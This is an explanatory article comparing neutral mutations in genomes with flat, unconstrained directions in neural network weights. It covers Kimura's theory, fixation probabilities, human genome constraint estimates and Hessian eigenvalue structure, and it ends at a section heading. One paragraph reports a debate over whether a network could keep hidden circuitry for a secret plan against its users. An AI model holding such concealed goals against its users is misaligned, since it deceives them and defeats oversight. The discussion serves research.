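# Neutral genetic variation and unconstrained directions in neural network weights

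## What are neutral mutations and flat directions, and why compare them?

A neutral mutation is a genetic change that makes no difference to how well its carrier survives and reproduces, or a difference too small for natural selection to act on. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a flat direction, a way of changing the weights of an artificial neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) that leaves the network's error on its training examples the same or nearly the same. Biologists have argued about neutral mutations since 1968, when the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that they account for most evolutionary change at the molecular level. Work on flat regions in the error surface of networks goes back to the 1990s. Researchers in the two fields have since begun to share a vocabulary because both want to know how much of the result natural selection or training determines,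 and what determines the rest.

### Selection and gradient training

An organism's genotype is its inherited DNA sequence, written in four chemical letters (A, C, G and T). Its phenotype is the set of traits that the sequence helps to produce, from the shape of a protein to the colour of a coat. A mutation is a change in the sequence, often a copying error. Fitness is the average number of offspring that carriers of a genotype leave, compared with others in the population. Natural selection follows from differences in fitness, as variants whose carriers leave more offspring tend to become more common over the generations and variants whose carriers leave fewer tend to die out. Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of variants, which can happen when, for example, the carrier of a beneficial variant dies young by chance. Selection acts on whole organisms, so a variant's success depends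 partly on the thousands of other variants in the same body, although sexual reproduction gradually separates them by reshuffling variants into new combinations.

Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained several small networks on images of handwritten digits. One of them has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, then two hidden layers of 50 units and ten outputs, one per digit, for a total of about 42,000 weights. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The values of the weights determine which function from images to digits the network computes. The loss measures the network's mistakes on the training examples. It is typically zero when the outputs match the correct answers and higher the further off they are.

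The gradient is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved by a tiny amount. Backpropagation is the algorithm that works out the whole list, by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss through the layers. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step against its own entry:

w_i ← w_i − η · ∂L/∂w_i

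Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of examples; Yu and Morozov used 64 images at a time out of 50,000. Each step calculates every weight's own effect on the loss, which is exact for tiny changes at the current weights on the current batch. Natural selection has no counterpart to that calculation.

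### The correspondence, and where it is loose

In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) call the set of all weight settings that produce a given function a "neutral space". They took the term from evolutionary research on how genotypes map to phenotypes, which is reviewed in *From genotypes to organisms* (2020).

| | Evolution | Network training |
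|---|---|---|
| What changes | genotype | weights |
| What it determines | phenotype | the function the network computes |
| Rule linking the two | genotype–phenotype map | parameter–function map |
| Objective | fitness | negative training loss |
| Neutral set | all genotypes with the same phenotype | all weight settings that compute the same function |

The loss takes a minus sign because selection tends to raise fitness while training lowers the loss.

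One of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the last row. Their network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave a single 0 or 1 as output. Seven such inputs allow 128 combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes everything the network does. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such strings, and the neutral set of each string is the set of all weight settings that produce it. Such a complete description is impractical for image networks, because a 28-by-28 picture with 256 grey levels allows 256^784 different inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the functions of image networks only by the labels they assign to the training and test images, so two networks that count as equal may still disagree about other images.

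Biologists face a similar ambiguity. As *Tierra's missing neutrality* explains, people who study genotype–phenotype maps call genotypes neutral when they produce the same phenotype, whereas Kimura's theory requires only equal fitness. When there is a fitness function, genotypes with the same phenotype have the same fitness, but quite different phenotypes can also be equally fit. Likewise, networks that compute the same function must have the same loss, but networks with the same loss may compute different functions. Zhang and colleagues therefore also define a larger set containing every weight setting with zero error on the training examples, whatever function it computes.

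The table pairs a genotype with a setting of the weights, but evolution involves a whole population of genotypes. Its members can occupy many points of a neutral set at once, while an ordinary training run follows one path through weight space, which has one axis per weight. Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (Skriloff, 2026) adapts a biological model by García-Galindo and Ahnert, in which the environment switches back and forth, to a small network that alternates between two sets of labels for the same 128 inputs. In the biological model, the size of the neutral set is one of four factors that control how well a genotype copes with both environments. Across Skriloff's 9,720 training runs, neutral-set size explained about 0.01 per cent of the variation in how close the network came to mastering both tasks, while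 the share of inputs on which the tasks disagreed explained 94 per cent.

Skriloff suggests the reason is that a population samples the whole neutral set, while a single run sits at one point in it. This is still a conjecture, which Skriloff proposes to test with ensembles of networks, and the tasks are tiny. Still, the result is a good reason to check whether conclusions about the size of neutral sets in genomes also hold for networks.

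Genomes change in discrete steps. A sequence of 1,000 letters has exactly 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one substitution, and the sequence's mutational robustness is the fraction of those neighbours that have the same phenotype as it does. Network weights can all change at once and by any amount, so the matching question is how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Researchers usually measure this curvature with the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

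Under certain assumptions, mutation and selection amount to a noisy form of gradient descent. The fitness function must be fixed, and the genome must consist of continuous numbers. Mutations must be tiny and equally likely in every direction, and each new mutant must either spread through the whole population or disappear before the next arises. The average step then points along the gradient of fitness. Real genomes depart from all of these assumptions.

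The last mismatch is that one genotype can produce different phenotypes in different environments, so the picture of many genotypes sharing one phenotype is an approximation, according to *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* (2018). A network's weights determine its function, while its input varies. The most useful comparison is therefore between environments and inputs. The environments in which a lineage has lived then correspond to the training distribution, the range of inputs from which the training examples come.

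### Three meanings of "unconstrained"

People can mean three different things when they say that an objective leaves part of a genome or a network unconstrained. Much confusion comes from mixing up these meanings, so each needs its own name.

A change is *silent* if it leaves the output the same for every input. Cells read the protein-coding parts of DNA three letters at a time, and six triplets, including TCT and TCC, specify the amino acid serine. A mutation from TCT to TCC therefore leaves the protein's sequence unchanged. Even this textbook case may not be strictly silent, because cells may translate some of the equivalent triplets more efficiently than others.

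Networks offer cleaner examples. Many use a unit known as a ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Double all the weights coming into such a unit, along with its bias (a constant that the unit adds to its total), and halve all the weights going out. The unit's output doubles, the next layer scales it back down, and the network behaves as before. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. If σ is the unit's nonlinear function, and σ(αz) = ασ(z) for every positive α, then

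(a/α) · σ(αw·x + αb) = a · σ(w·x + b)

for every input x, where w and a are the incoming and outgoing weights and b is the bias. Since α can take any positive value, these settings form a continuous curve through weight space. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, reserve the term functional symmetry for changes that pass this strict test, with identical output on all possible data. They treat changes that preserve the output only on some of the data as a looser category.

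That looser category contains the *untested* changes, which alter behaviour only on inputs that never enter the objective. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* describes the biological version, conditional neutrality, in which a gene variant affects the phenotype in one environment but not in another. Such variants can build up unnoticed and then have large effects when the environment changes. *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* describes an experiment by Hayden and colleagues on ribozymes, RNA molecules that act as enzymes. Populations with a large store of hidden variation adapted six times faster to a new chemical environment than populations with little. The variants were not strictly silent, although they had no visible effect on the phenotype before the change.

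Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, deliberately produced the same situation in networks. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and another accepts only strings whose brackets nest properly. Both rules fit the training data, because every training string satisfied both or neither. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of that kind. On strings where the rules disagree, such as ")(", some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a small group used the first symbol alone. The networks differed in depth and other settings, so they do not all share one weight space, but among those with two or three layers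 the random seed also influenced which rule emerged.

A change is *weak* if it affects the objective, but too little for the process to act on it. Whether a mutation is weak depends partly on the population. Under a rule of thumb from Kimura's work, a mutation counts as neutral when its effect on fitness is smaller than 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. Suppose a mutation lowers its carriers' fitness by one part in 10,000. With an Ne of 1,000, the threshold is one part in 2,000, so chance largely decides the mutation's fate. With an Ne of a million, the threshold is one part in two million, and selection will almost certainly remove the mutation.

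In a network, the corresponding quantities are the curvature, the learning rate η and the length of training. Close to a minimum, along a direction in which the Hessian has eigenvalue h, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1, the distance halves in about seven steps if h is 1, but takes about seven million steps to halve if h is one millionth. Few training runs of small networks last that long. Backpropagation still computes the gradient along that direction correctly, but the gradient is so small that variation between random batches can swamp it.

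The usual measurements do not separate the three cases. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) counts a mutation as neutral if it shifts fitness by less than a chosen tolerance, and defines robustness as the fraction of neighbouring genotypes that meet this criterion. A mutation can meet it because it is silent, because the laboratory measured fitness only in an environment where the mutation has no effect, or because its effect is small. A Hessian eigenvalue close to zero is ambiguous in the same way. A high robustness score or a large number of near-zero eigenvalues is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a new environment or on new inputs.

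That gap bears on a dispute about AI safety. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* quotes and answers an essay in which Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that a network could not keep circuitry for a secret plan against its users, because gradient descent would dismantle that circuitry and reuse it to improve performance. Natural selection is noisy and acts on whole organisms, so it can leave parts of a genome to chance. The comparison raises the question of whether a network's internals must track its training objective if every weight gets exact credit.

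## How much of a genome does natural selection pin down?

By current estimates, natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of the letters in the human genome. At most other positions, a mutation affects fitness too little for selection to remove it. Long before anyone could read a whole genome, Kimura calculated how fast proteins change and concluded that most of the change came from neutral mutations, because selection could not be driving it.

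### Kimura's argument from speed

A substitution happens when a new variant replaces the old one throughout a species. By the 1960s biochemists could estimate how many substitutions separated two species by comparing the amino acids in the same protein. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), Kimura averaged the results for haemoglobin, cytochrome c and one other protein, and found that a chain of 100 amino acids had changed about once every 28 million years.

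Even at that slow rate, substitutions would be frequent across a mammal's whole genome because it is so large. A chain of 100 amino acids is encoded by 300 letters of DNA, and Kimura assumed a genome of 4 billion letters, or about 13 million stretches of that length. If all of them changed at the same rate, a substitution would occur somewhere in the genome every 2.1 years. Protein comparisons also miss synonymous mutations, which change a letter without changing the amino acid. Kimura estimated that these make up a fifth of all letter changes, which shortens the interval to a little under two years.

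In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had estimated how fast selection could replace variants. For a better variant to take over, carriers of the old one must leave fewer offspring. Over a whole replacement, the missing offspring add up to about 30 times the population, almost regardless of how strong the selection is. If a species can spare a tenth of its reproduction in each generation, one replacement takes about 300 generations. Kimura's rate was more than a hundred times faster. He concluded that no mammal species could lose enough offspring to sustain that rate unless most substitutions were nearly neutral, because a neutral variant can spread without causing any individual to leave fewer offspring.

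Jack Lester King and Thomas Jukes reached a similar conclusion a year later in "Non-Darwinian Evolution". But according to Dietrich and Aronson, they faulted Kimura for ignoring how many mutations are lethal and for assuming that most mammalian DNA consists of genes. The blog Sandwalk (2013) describes their paper as one of the first to predict that much of the human genome has no function.

The objection about genes seriously weakens the argument from the cost of selection. The geneticist James Crow, in *Darwinian and Non-Darwinian Evolution*, calculated that with only 10,000 genes, even Haldane's strict limit allows about the rate of protein change that biochemists had observed. Haldane also assumed that each replacement requires its own separate deaths. If selection instead removes every individual below some overall standard, one death can contribute to many replacements, though Crow doubted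 that selection in nature is often that sharp. De Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues, in *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate* (2024), list the cost of selection among the invalid arguments against the selectionist view.

Neutral theory survived because King and Jukes had other evidence. Crow recounts that they pointed to the steady pace of protein change and to a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that seemed unharmed by an extremely high mutation rate. They also noted that the genetic code and the frequencies of the four nucleotides largely predict which amino acids proteins contain. According to Dietrich and Aronson, King and Jukes estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of nucleotide changes were neutral. Selection removes the harmful majority, so this small minority can still make up most of the changes that spread. Crow likewise calculated that a neutral share of one tenth of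 mutations would account for the observed rate.

### Why the neutral rate equals the mutation rate

Consider a population of N individuals, each with two copies of every gene, so that there are 2N copies in all. Let μ be the rate of neutral mutation per copy per generation. Each generation then produces 2Nμ new neutral mutations. A new mutation starts as one copy among 2N. Drift favours no copy over another, so the chance that this one will eventually be the ancestor of all of them, which geneticists call fixation, is 1/(2N). The rate of substitution k is the product:

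k = 2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

A large population produces more neutral mutations than a small one, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over, so the rate at which neutral mutations take over does not depend on population size. Kimura later described this result as implicit in his 1968 paper.

If μ now stands for the rate of all mutations and f for the share that are neutral, then k = fμ. Proteins that tolerate few changes should therefore evolve slowly, and the positions that are free to vary should change at similar rates in every protein. Crow reports a comparison of pigs and horses that fits these predictions. At most a tenth of the positions in cytochrome c are free to vary, compared with 95 per cent in fibrinopeptide A, a fragment involved in blood clotting. Since the species split, cytochrome c had accumulated 0.50 substitutions per variable position and fibrinopeptide A had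 accumulated 0.72.

Haemoglobin shows how steady the pace of amino acid change can be. Its alpha and beta chains descend from a single gene that duplicated before fish and mammals diverged. Human beta differs from carp alpha at 77 of 139 positions and from human alpha at 75, although the two human chains evolved in the same line of animals the whole time.

The molecular clock does not settle how much of evolution is neutral. Proteins seem to change at a steady rate per year, but geneticists measure mutation rates per generation, so mouse proteins should change faster than human ones. The biologist John Gillespie argued for decades that protein evolution is also less regular than neutral theory implies, and that models driven mainly by selection can produce a rough clock too. De Jong and colleagues do not accept the clock's irregularity as an argument against neutrality, or its rough constancy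 as an argument for it.

The theory also has trouble explaining variation within a species, which should rise in proportion to μ and the effective population size, Ne. Variation differs far less between species than the number of individuals does, a puzzle called Lewontin's paradox. *Half a Century of Controversy* (Galtier, 2024) reviews the explanations. Repeated population crashes or selection on neighbouring DNA could keep variation low. When a beneficial variant spreads through a population, it carries the letters around it along, and the alternatives to those letters disappear. Selection on nearby DNA can therefore affect whether a letter spreads or disappears, even if that letter makes no difference to fitness.

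### When a small effect is as good as none

Many mutations do have some effect, and Kimura also worked out the chance that these will reach fixation. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses a general form of his equation. For one new copy in a population with two copies per individual, and with Ne equal to the actual number N, it becomes

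u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

where s is the proportional effect of one copy on its carrier's fitness. As s approaches zero, u approaches 1/(2N), the neutral value. For small s, the ratio of u to that value is close to S/(1 − e^(−S)), with S = 4Ns. The table applies this to a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000.

| Ne | S, for s = −0.00001 | Chance of fixation, relative to a neutral mutation |
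|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.4 | 81% |
| 50,000 | −2 | 31% |
| 100,000 | −4 | 7.5% |
| 1,000,000 | −40 | less than one part in a thousand trillion |

The row for 50,000 is exactly at the usual threshold, |s| = 1/(2Ne), where selection already cuts the chance of fixation by more than two thirds. The threshold marks the middle of a gradual change. Crow's stricter definition of neutral requires |s| to be much smaller than 1/Ne.

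In 1973 Kimura's colleague Tomoko Ohta proposed that many substitutions are slightly harmful, and that small populations accumulate them because drift outweighs weak selection. Her nearly neutral theory also offered a way to reconcile the molecular clock with differences in generation time. Large animals breed slowly, which should slow their evolution, but they also tend to have small populations, which lets more of the slightly harmful mutations spread.

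Researchers can test how population size affects selection by comparing nonsynonymous mutations, which change an amino acid, with synonymous ones, which don't. The ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous substitutions should be higher in species with a small effective population size (Ne). Ne is hard to measure in the wild, so researchers use traits such as body size and longevity as stand-ins. Galtier reports extensive support for this prediction from plants and animals.

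The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch extended the reasoning from single mutations to whole biological systems. For example, as selection improves the accuracy with which cells copy DNA, fewer errors remain to prevent, so each further improvement brings a smaller benefit. Once that benefit drops below about 1/(2Ne), selection can no longer favour the improvement, and accuracy stalls at what Lynch calls the drift barrier, which should be lower in smaller populations.

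Some of the evidence fits well. Galtier cites work showing that sequences controlling gene activity stay similar in rodents, whose Ne is relatively large, and decay in primates, whose Ne is small. Studies of gene expression and of splicing, in which cells cut and join RNA copies of genes, mostly agree. Lynch's proposal that low Ne also explains the large, cluttered genomes of animals and plants has less support. Ne predicts genome size poorly in bacteria, and comparisons among animals and among plants have given mixed results. Galtier suggests that the mutations with the largest effects on genome size, such as whole-genome duplication, may be under strong selection for other reasons, while small insertions may be neutral at almost any Ne.

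### Counting the constrained letters in the human genome

A DNA position that has changed more slowly across species than expected from drift alone has probably been under selection. The Zoonomia project applied this idea to the aligned genomes of 240 placental mammals. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (Sullivan, Meadows and colleagues, 2023) scored 2.85 billion human positions and identified about 101 million, or 3.53 per cent, as constrained. It used a strict threshold, at which no more than one in twenty of the identified positions were expected to be false positives.

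More of the genome shows some constraint, but the signal is too weak to single out individual letters. Sullivan and colleagues put the total at about 13 per cent in their preprint. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting 2023) gives the lower published estimate of at least 332 million letters, or 11.6 per cent of 2.85 billion. Some sources give 10.7 per cent, which is the same 332 million as a share of a full genome of about 3.1 billion letters.

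Comparing species misses functions that arose recently in one lineage. An earlier estimate that Ponting cites put such lineage-specific sequence at about half of all constrained DNA in placental mammals. The Zoonomia method also did not account for large-scale differences in mutation rate across the genome, so a region that rarely mutates could look protected by selection. When the team started from other species instead of humans, the total ranged from 239 to 367 million letters, too wide a spread to tell whether mammals really differ.

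Variation among living people gives a separate estimate. Harmful variants seldom become common, so positions under selection have an excess of rare variants. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) used this signal in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* to estimate how harmful new mutations are in DNA that does not code for protein. They inferred that about 17 per cent of mutations are harmful in regions with some biochemical sign of activity, which make up 53 per cent of the genome. This is equivalent to 9.0 to 9.2 per cent of the genome, or 7.7 per cent after correcting for a bias they found in simulations.

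"Harmful" here means that |s| is above 0.00001. Between 79 and 85 per cent of these mutations are only weakly harmful, with |s| below 0.001. At an Ne of 10,000, a common long-term figure for humans, a mutation with |s| of 0.00001 is still 81 per cent as likely to become fixed as a neutral one. Selection therefore barely constrains part of the 9 per cent. By contrast, Di and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 20 per cent of mutations that change an amino acid were neutral and about 25 per cent were strongly harmful.

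The method gives shares for whole classes of positions and cannot identify which letters matter. It also uses nearby DNA with no sign of activity as its neutral baseline, so it would miss selection there. Selection on neighbouring DNA could also cause errors. In simulations by Di and colleagues, their method overestimated the harmful share more at double the normal mutation rate than at the normal rate.

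The two approaches roughly agree on how many letters are constrained, but much less on which ones. Di and colleagues found that the 5 per cent of positions most conserved across primates hold only about 17 per cent of the harmful mutations, and the top 20 per cent hold 45.5 per cent. At positions that are highly conserved in primates but not in mammals as a whole, about half of new mutations are still harmful in people. This suggests that the positions selection protects change over tens of millions of years. Neither approach can detect DNA whose length matters but whose sequence does not.

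Biochemical activity is a poor guide to constraint. Ponting notes that 88 per cent of the 15.6 million sites where gene-regulating proteins bind to human DNA showed no conservation across the 240 mammals. He infers that such binding rarely affects how genes work.

### How much protein change is adaptive?

Few biologists now dispute that most change in a large genome like ours is neutral. De Jong and colleagues describe the neutral view of whole-genome evolution as generally accepted for many species, and say the remaining dispute is about proteins. Both sides agree that many mutations are harmful and that selection removes them, but they disagree about how often selection favours the changes that spread.

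The standard test, which John McDonald and Martin Kreitman introduced in 1991, uses synonymous changes as a neutral yardstick. Suppose that members of a species differ from one another at 100 synonymous and 20 nonsynonymous positions, and that the species differs from a relative at 200 synonymous positions. If drift alone were at work, the ratio would stay the same, and there should be 40 nonsynonymous differences from the relative. If there are 60, the extra 20 are candidates for adaptation, a share of one third. In general the adaptive share α is

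α = 1 − (D_S × P_N) / (D_N × P_S)

where D counts differences between species, P counts variants within one, and the subscripts stand for synonymous and nonsynonymous.

Estimates of α run from almost zero to about 90 per cent, as Galtier reports, partly because researchers have analysed different genes with different methods. Slightly harmful variants lower the estimate because they persist within a species but rarely reach fixation. Favoured changes that merely repair damage drift did earlier, when the population was small, raise it. Biased gene conversion, a bias in DNA repair that passes on G and C more often than A and T, also raises it by spreading variants in a pattern that looks like selection but is unrelated to fitness. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution*, argue that selection against harmful mutations has confounded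 the signals of positive selection.

Galtier nonetheless concludes that the data clearly reject the founders' claim that most observable changes are neutral, but that drift indisputably matters in protein evolution. De Jong and colleagues are more reserved, finding that many tests refute only strict neutrality, a position that leaves out harmful mutations and that neither camp holds. In many species the excess of nonsynonymous differences is real, so a substantial share of protein change is probably not neutral. That share may not be a majority, and the estimates differ so much that the founders could be right about some lineages and wrong about others. Researchers also keep neutral theory as a baseline for practical reasons. The population geneticist Matthew Hahn, one of its critics, told Quanta Magazine's *Neutral Theory of Evolution Challenged by Evidence for DNA Selection* (2018) that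 it spares researchers from estimating the strength of selection and several other hard-to-measure quantities.

### Are synonymous mutations a safe yardstick?

The test fails if synonymous changes are not neutral. In 2022 Shen, Song, Li and Zhang reported in *Nature* that most are not neutral in yeast. They built 8,341 strains, each with one mutation in one of 21 genes, and measured how well they grew in a rich medium. Three quarters of the synonymous mutations significantly reduced fitness, and their effects were distributed much like those of nonsynonymous mutations. Leonid Kruglyak and colleagues replied that the experiment lacked adequate controls for differences that might have arisen while the strains were being made. Shen and colleagues stood by their result.

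The strong claim that synonymous and nonsynonymous mutations are about equally harmful is hard to reconcile with the long-term record, in which synonymous substitutions are more common. The weaker claim that selection acts on some synonymous mutations is not controversial. Early studies of yeasts and bacteria with large effective population sizes found selection among synonymous codons in highly expressed genes, whereas in large vertebrates the surrounding DNA mostly determines which codon appears.

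Zhang's group uses a long-term Ne of about 10 million for yeast, which puts the neutrality threshold, 1/(2Ne), at a fitness difference of 5 × 10^−8. No growth experiment can detect a difference that small, so a mutation can look neutral in every laboratory test and still be subject to selection in the wild.

### Beneficial mutations that never take over

The same 21 genes supplied part of the data for a more ambitious challenge to neutral theory. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, pooled experiments of this kind in yeast and *E. coli* and found that around 1 per cent of amino-acid changes are beneficial. Beneficial mutations are much more likely than neutral ones to reach fixation. In a population of 10 million cells with one gene copy each, a neutral mutation has a one in 10 million chance,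 while a mutation that raises fitness by a thousandth has a chance of about one in 500, which is 20,000 times higher. Even if all the other mutations were neutral, the beneficial 1 per cent would supply more than 99 per cent of substitutions.

The historical record looks nothing like that, since proteins change slowly and much of the change looks neutral. Song and colleagues explain the difference by antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation that helps in one environment harms in another. The environment usually changes before the mutation has spread through the whole population, and selection then removes it. The mutations that do reach fixation are mostly neutral, even though selection acts throughout.

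To test this, the team let yeast evolve for 800 generations in changing environments and compared them with populations in constant ones. They sequenced one cell line per population and counted a mutation as beneficial if its gene had mutated in at least two of 12 replicate populations. Populations in changing environments had a smaller share of beneficial mutations and a lower ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous changes.

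The journal's *Peer Review File* records the study's review by four reviewers. One objected that none of the 21 genes was essential for life, and that mutations in essential genes are more often disastrous. Song and colleagues answered that fewer than a fifth of the genes in either organism are essential, and that their conclusion held even with a tenfold lower rate of beneficial mutation. The same reviewer pointed out that slower adaptation in changing environments is compatible with neutral theory, and that the yeast experiment had not measured neutrality. The team narrowed its wording to say that changing environments prevent beneficial mutations from reaching fixation. Another reviewer thought the draft had made neutral theory into a straw man, and a third remarked that most biologists no longer accept the theory. A commentary in the same journal, *Deep mutational scans clarify the record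 of evolution* (2025), credits the study with reconciling the laboratory results with the long-term record.

The explanation depends on trade-offs being common among beneficial mutations, and evidence on that is mixed. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, tested 80 single mutations in *E. coli* on different carbon sources. Only about 4 per cent of the beneficial ones were harmful on another. Switching carbon sources is a mild change, though, and harsher changes might reveal more trade-offs. *Beyond Fixation* describes laboratory populations in which genetic variation persisted under intense selection, and proposes that trade-offs between components of fitness are the cause.

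Olivier Tenaillon, who reviewed the paper, noted that the environment has to change about as fast as a beneficial mutation spreads. If it changes much more slowly, the mutation takes over the population, and if it changes much faster, the mutation barely spreads. He also doubted the paper's suggestion that the process may matter even more in multicellular organisms than in microbes, because an animal lives through many conditions and has many tissues. A mutation's effect on fitness is already an average over all of them, so fewer mutations should be beneficial for a while and harmful later.

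## Which changes to a network's weights leave its loss unchanged?

Biologists have to compare DNA sequences to infer which changes are neutral. For a neural network, anyone with the training data can write the loss as a function of the weights and calculate which weight changes do not affect it. The calculation is shortest for a network with only two weights.

### A network with two weights

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies x by b and the output multiplies the result by a, so the network computes abx. Suppose the correct answer is always x itself, and the inputs have an average square of 1. Half the average squared error is then

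L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss depends only on the product of the two weights, ab, and is zero wherever ab = 1. These points form a smooth curve with two mirror-image branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The network computes the same function at every point on the curve, so moving along it is a silent change.

At any point on the curve, the Hessian is

[ b²  1 ]
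[ 1  a² ]

and its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero belongs to the direction (a, −b), which runs along the curve, and a² + b² belongs to (b, a), which runs straight across it. The same function can therefore sit at a flat place or a sharp one.

| Weights (a, b) | Function | Non-zero eigenvalue | Loss after adding 0.1 to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | 0.005 |
| (2, 0.5) | x | 4.25 | 0.02 |
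| (10, 0.1) | x | 100.01 | 0.5 |

A zero eigenvalue describes only very small steps. A straight step from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) gives a product of 1 − t² and a loss of ½t⁴, which is tiny for small t but not zero. To keep the loss at exactly zero, the weights must move along the curve where their product stays 1. Some other models have no such curve. For instance, the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its only minimum. The learning coefficient of singular learning theory accounts for such cases.

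### Exact symmetries in larger networks

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the next layer's inputs unchanged. A layer of 50 different units has 50! orderings, about 3 × 10^64, and each puts the same network at a different point in weight space. Because these points are separate, swapping units does not let the weights change gradually at constant loss, and it adds no zero eigenvalues.

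Rescaling a ReLU unit adds a flat direction, just as trading b against a does in the two-weight model. A ReLU network of the size that Yu and Morozov trained would have 100 such directions, one per hidden unit, among its roughly 42,000 weights. Classifiers have a few more, because they usually convert their output scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) shows that, with the standard loss for classifiers, this gives the Hessian at least one zero eigenvalue for every unit in the last hidden layer.

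Networks without any nonlinear function have far more freedom. If the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ and the next layer multiplies the result by W₂, any invertible matrix M can go between them:

W₂M⁻¹ · MW₁ = W₂W₁

With N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs, the network has N² + NC weights. The choice of M accounts for N² flat directions, and only NC directions have any curvature, because the network as a whole computes a single C-by-N matrix. The two-weight model is the case N = C = 1. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) attributes such degeneracy partly to how the weights represent the function, not to the function itself.

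### Why most Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero

Since the 1990s, researchers have repeatedly found that the Hessians of trained networks have many eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger ones, often about one per class. A ReLU network has far too few exact symmetries to explain so many near-zero eigenvalues. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, trace them to the symmetries of linear networks, which ReLUs break only weakly.

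They started with a linear network of 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, which has 460 weights and 400 zero eigenvalues. They gradually made it nonlinear by multiplying negative totals by 1 − ε and raising ε from 0 (a linear network) to 1 (an ordinary ReLU network). Throughout, they measured the Hessian at a point where the network fits its target perfectly. Twenty eigenvalues stayed at zero, one for each hidden unit's scaling factor. The other 380 rose roughly in proportion to ε², and even at ε = 1 all but three remained smaller than the 60 eigenvalues that had been large from the start.

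Kühn and Rosenow ran a second test on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units and 410,880 weights. They copied the trained weights into a linear version of the network and calculated that only 900 directions in this version should have substantial curvature. They then measured how much of each of the real network's Hessian eigenvectors lay within the linear version's flat directions. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 eigenvectors with the highest curvature lay almost entirely outside the flat directions. The eigenvectors after the first 900 lay almost entirely within them, but this proves little by itself because a random direction would have an overlap of 99.8 per cent. The result for the first 900 is much more striking because the flat directions they avoid make up nearly the whole space.

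Of the linear version's 409,980 flat directions, 383,232 leave its function unchanged on every input. In the real network, most of these have slight curvature, so changes along them have a weak effect rather than none. The linear version's other 26,748 flat directions alter only the response to kinds of variation that the training images almost entirely lack, so they are untested. The eigenvalues alone do not distinguish the two groups.

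Kühn and Rosenow got a clean boundary at 900 by first processing the images so that 100 directions of variation had equal strength and the rest had much less. With the original images the boundary blurs, although the leading eigenvectors still overlap much less with the flat directions than the others do. The network classified only 53 per cent of new images correctly, which is normal for this simple design. Kühn and Rosenow expect the same mechanism in the fully connected parts of Transformers, but outside fully connected networks they tested only a small convolutional one.

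Arjevani offers a rival account based on symmetries of the Hessian itself, which can come from the data and the network together. For example, when a small ReLU network separates two clusters of points and has no bias on its final layer, the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues come in equal pairs. Restoring the bias splits two of these pairs, turning the leading pair into two outliers, but the large group of zero eigenvalues remains. In most of Arjevani's settings, exact weight symmetries explain only a vanishing share of the zero eigenvalues. This is consistent with Kühn and Rosenow's account, in which near-zero directions come mostly from symmetries that the ReLUs have already broken. Nobody has yet shown how much of a large network's spectrum each account explains.

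Arjevani also warns that some measured zeros may be artefacts of the calculation. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so standard software reports its second derivative as zero. But the kink between the pieces is in different places for different inputs, so the average over many inputs can be curved. If a unit computes ReLU(x − w) and x has a standard normal distribution, the average output has a curvature of about 0.4 at w = 0, while the software returns zero.

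### Inputs that the network does not tell apart

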